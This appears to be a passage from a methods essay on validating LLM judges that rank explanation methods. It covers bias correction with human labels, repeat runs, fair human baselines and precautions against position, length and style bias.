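If a judge gives every item the same verdict, J is zero and no correction is possible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch of conversations in which an LLM judge flagged no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. Grok's verdicts on actionability in Porbeck and colleagues' study could not be corrected either, because they were all passes.

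### The cost of labels

Once a researcher has labels for each method, the judge may no longer be needed. For the example, Lee and colleagues' variance formula and the corresponding one for PPI++ give the number of labels required for a 95% interval 10 points wide, assuming the judge has already rated an unlimited number of explanations.

| Use of the labels | Labels for A | Labels for B |
|---|---|---|
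| Count the valid explanations, ignore the judge | 320 | 370 |
| Correct the judge's pass rate | 540 | 5,300 |
| PPI++ | 200 | 345 |

Correcting the pass rate takes more labels than ignoring the judge, about 14 times as many for B. PPI++ saves over a third of the labels for A. It saves only about 7% for B, the method the judge is most biased towards, because the judge can hardly tell B's valid explanations from its invalid ones.

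Lee and colleagues give a more encouraging figure of about 200 labels for correcting a pass rate. Their judge has the same error rates as A in this example, but its pass rate is 30%, equal to its false-acceptance rate, so the formula gives a valid share of zero. This case is unusually favourable for getting a narrow interval.

They also calculate that the correction beats human labels alone only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time, assuming it is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena qualified, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini qualified on an easier benchmark. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a proof that bias correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates.

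PPI requires the labelled explanations to resemble the rest. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the share of right answers differs between the labelled set and the full set. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions also assume that researchers choose what to label without looking at earlier results. The paper develops a version for rankings without that assumption. A researcher who keeps adding labels for whichever two methods are currently closest would need such a version.

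### Repeat runs

A judge needs validation before anyone relies on its ranking, and the easiest check is to run it again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared the same two good answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. About half of the questions had almost no disagreement, and the rest averaged 23.6%. The order of the answers varied at random, so position bias may account for some of the disagreement.

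The majority verdict from 11 runs matched that from 50 runs 95% of the time. For the unstable questions, the verdict from 15 runs matched only 90% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero cut the variation to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases. Repeating a single prompt, however many times, would not reveal this sensitivity to wording. The study covers only two small models from one company, and the answers were deliberately close in quality.

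The paper treats verdicts that differ from the majority as incorrect, but the majority can be wrong too. Suppose the judge in the worked example errs at random, so that every invalid explanation from B has a 70% chance of passing on each run. Taking the majority verdict of 11 runs then passes 92% of B's invalid explanations, compared with 8% of A's. The pass rates become 72% for A and 97% for B, and B's false lead grows from 10 points to about 25. Averaging the runs instead would leave the lead at 10 points, so neither method would correct it.

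*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms of measurement theory for this distinction. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results when repeated and valid if it reflects the quality it is supposed to measure, so repeat runs test only reliability.

SAGE, a test that needs no human labels, has the same limit because it measures only whether a judge is consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare every pair among six answers to a question, in both orders. They counted the verdicts that changed with the order, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where all six answers came from the same model. Having judges write their own scoring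 guide first reduced order-dependent verdicts by 16.1%. The test is useful for explanation methods, whose outputs may also be close in quality, but a judge that always picked the longer explanation would get a perfect score.

### Judges from several model families

Using judges from different developers can reveal whether a ranking depends on the judge. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), three different models came first on the benchmark MT-Bench depending on which of five judges did the scoring. One model tied for first place under its own judgment but came last in the combined ranking. But on a second benchmark, MindEval, four of the five judges produced identical rankings. Research cited in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* found that judges tend to disagree most about pairs that are close in quality, so the choice of judge matters less when the methods differ widely in quality.

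In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge, because the judges tended to disagree with people on the same items. Combining verdicts can dilute one judge's preference for its own writing, but it doesn't remove a preference that all the judges share. Separate results for each judge are therefore more informative than a single combined score, because they show whether the judges disagree about which method is better. The ranking is unreliable if they do, though judges that agree may still share a bias.

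### A fair human baseline

Researchers usually validate a judge by measuring how well its scores agree with the average or median of several people's scores, then comparing that with how well the people agree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this comparison makes the judge look better than it is. A median smooths out the quirks of individual raters, so it is easier to agree with than any one rater.

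To solve this, they give people the same advantage. They hold out each rater in turn and compare that person's scores with the median of the others. They applied the method to three existing datasets about software, using the judge that had done best in each original study. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| What the judge rated | Judge with the median | People with each other | Held-out person with the median of the rest |
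|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a summary covers what Java code does | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| How well a message describes a code change | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| How well a message explains the reason for a change | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Readability of code | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

In the last two rows, the judge looks better than people under the usual comparison but falls below them under the fair one, though for readability the shortfall could be chance. The third row is the most relevant here because it concerns a kind of explanation, and the judge also came closest to people there. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the original judges.

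The study also casts doubt on claims that LLM judges outperform people on disputed items. For code summaries on which all three raters disagreed, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the median far better than people agreed with one another. But the researchers had selected these items because the raters disagreed, which guarantees poor agreement among people. To test the effect of this selection, they put a held-out person in the judge's place and used the remaining two raters to pick the disputed items. The person also showed an apparent advantage, which was larger than GPT-4-turbo's on the same items.

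Studies of explanations should use the same baseline and compute it separately for each criterion, because a correlation pooled over criteria, like XAI-Arena's, can hide a wrong ranking of methods. They should also publish each rater's scores, since averages aren't enough to compute the baseline. If a judge matches the held-out person, that shows only that it rates explanations as people do.

### Human raters are swayed by style too

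A defender of LLM judges can reply that style sways people too, so human ratings are not a gold standard. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found signs of bias even when annotators marked specific errors, and proposed that annotators are more likely to believe confident or complex wording. In Feng and colleagues' study, human annotators gave inconsistent verdicts on about a third of pairs in complex tasks and were less consistent than the best LLM judges.

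Length influences people as well. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators who compared outputs side by side recovered the intended order of quality much better than those who filled in a detailed scoring guide, but about 66% of the comparisons' above-chance advantage was associated with length. The better outputs also tended to be longer, so this figure includes both bias and legitimate credit for content.

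*Style over Substance* (2026) examined which of two descriptions of emotions people prefer. A rule that favoured whichever system had won more often in other data matched people's choices on 66% of pairs, and it worked about as well when the two descriptions had similar lengths. The paper concludes that people's choices follow each system's recognisable style, but part of the pattern could also arise because some systems write better descriptions.

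Chehbouni and colleagues argue that agreement with human ratings validates a judge only if those ratings are themselves valid. They found that studies using the same human ratings of summaries gave LLM judges different definitions of "fluency", different scales and different formats, which makes it unclear what an agreement figure measures.

The reply weakens the case for human labels without strengthening the case for LLM judges. Human labels meant to remove a judge's bias can introduce bias of their own. In the worked example, if people mistakenly approve 10 of B's 40 invalid narratives and none of A's, both methods appear to have 70 valid narratives, and a correction based on these labels would produce a tie. With 11 mistakes, B would be ahead.

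How much people and judges share a bias also varies. Most of Soumik's LLM judges strongly preferred markdown to plain text, but the two human raters chose it only slightly more often, so human labels would have exposed that bias. The best labels for validity come from a check that does not depend on how the explanation reads, such as rerunning the classifier with the cited features changed. People are still the right source of labels for whether an explanation is clear to them.

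### What each precaution leaves

Several precautions can reduce the difference in bias before any correction. Each one addresses a particular bias and leaves others untouched.

| Precaution | What it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Put all explanations in a common format | Preference for markdown, lists or prose | Wording, length and how convincing the content seems |
| Match length, or correct for it by regression | Verbosity bias | Style, and lost credit for useful detail |
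| Show both orders | Position bias | Any preference for a feature of the text itself |
| Remove method names and dates | Reputation and recency labels | Recognisable layouts, such as LIME's ranges |
| Include control explanations | Hidden rewards for empty or irrelevant text | Errors that the controls do not resemble |
| Score each criterion separately | Vague overall verdicts | One general impression that colours every score |
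| Repeat the runs | Random variation | Every stable bias |
| Use several model families | A judge's preference for its own style | Biases that the judges share |

To put explanations in a common format, a fixed template is safer than an LLM rewrite, which can remove information. This probably happened to the attributions in Hong and Roth's simulation test.

When an LLM judge scores several criteria separately, the scores may not measure separate qualities. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four LLM judges score chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and give an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the scores correlated above 0.93. It is surprising that conciseness and completeness correlate so closely, even though good chatbots may well do well on every criterion. The five scores also often failed to account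 for the overall verdict, leaving 26% of its variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning.

Feuer and colleagues also criticise the benchmark they studied for converting verdicts into Elo ratings, which place every model on a single scale. The resulting ranking looks almost perfectly stable even when the verdicts are noisy or contradictory. A table of wins and losses between explanation methods would show contradictions that are not visible in a single rating.

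Higher agreement with people does not prove that a precaution reduced a particular bias. Running the elaborate prompt in both orders shifted four of Soumik's five judges towards longer text, but it also raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Researchers should therefore measure the bias itself before and after adding a precaution.

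Control explanations, such as an empty text or one that only names the class, can help estimate how often the judge accepts bad explanations from each method, but they must resemble the method's real mistakes. For example, researchers could take valid explanations from A and B, reverse the stated effect of one important feature in each, and count how many the judge still accepts. This gives a separate false-acceptance rate for each method without human labels. The estimate will be off if the planted errors are easier or harder to notice than natural ones.

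If even this is impossible, a researcher can report how much bias it would take to overturn the result. In the worked example, suppose the researcher knows only the pass rates, 72% for A and 82% for B, and assumes that the judge accepts 90% of valid explanations from both methods and 30% of A's invalid ones. B is then actually better than A only if the judge accepts fewer than about 63% of B's invalid explanations. Readers can decide whether that is plausible for a method that writes fluent narratives.
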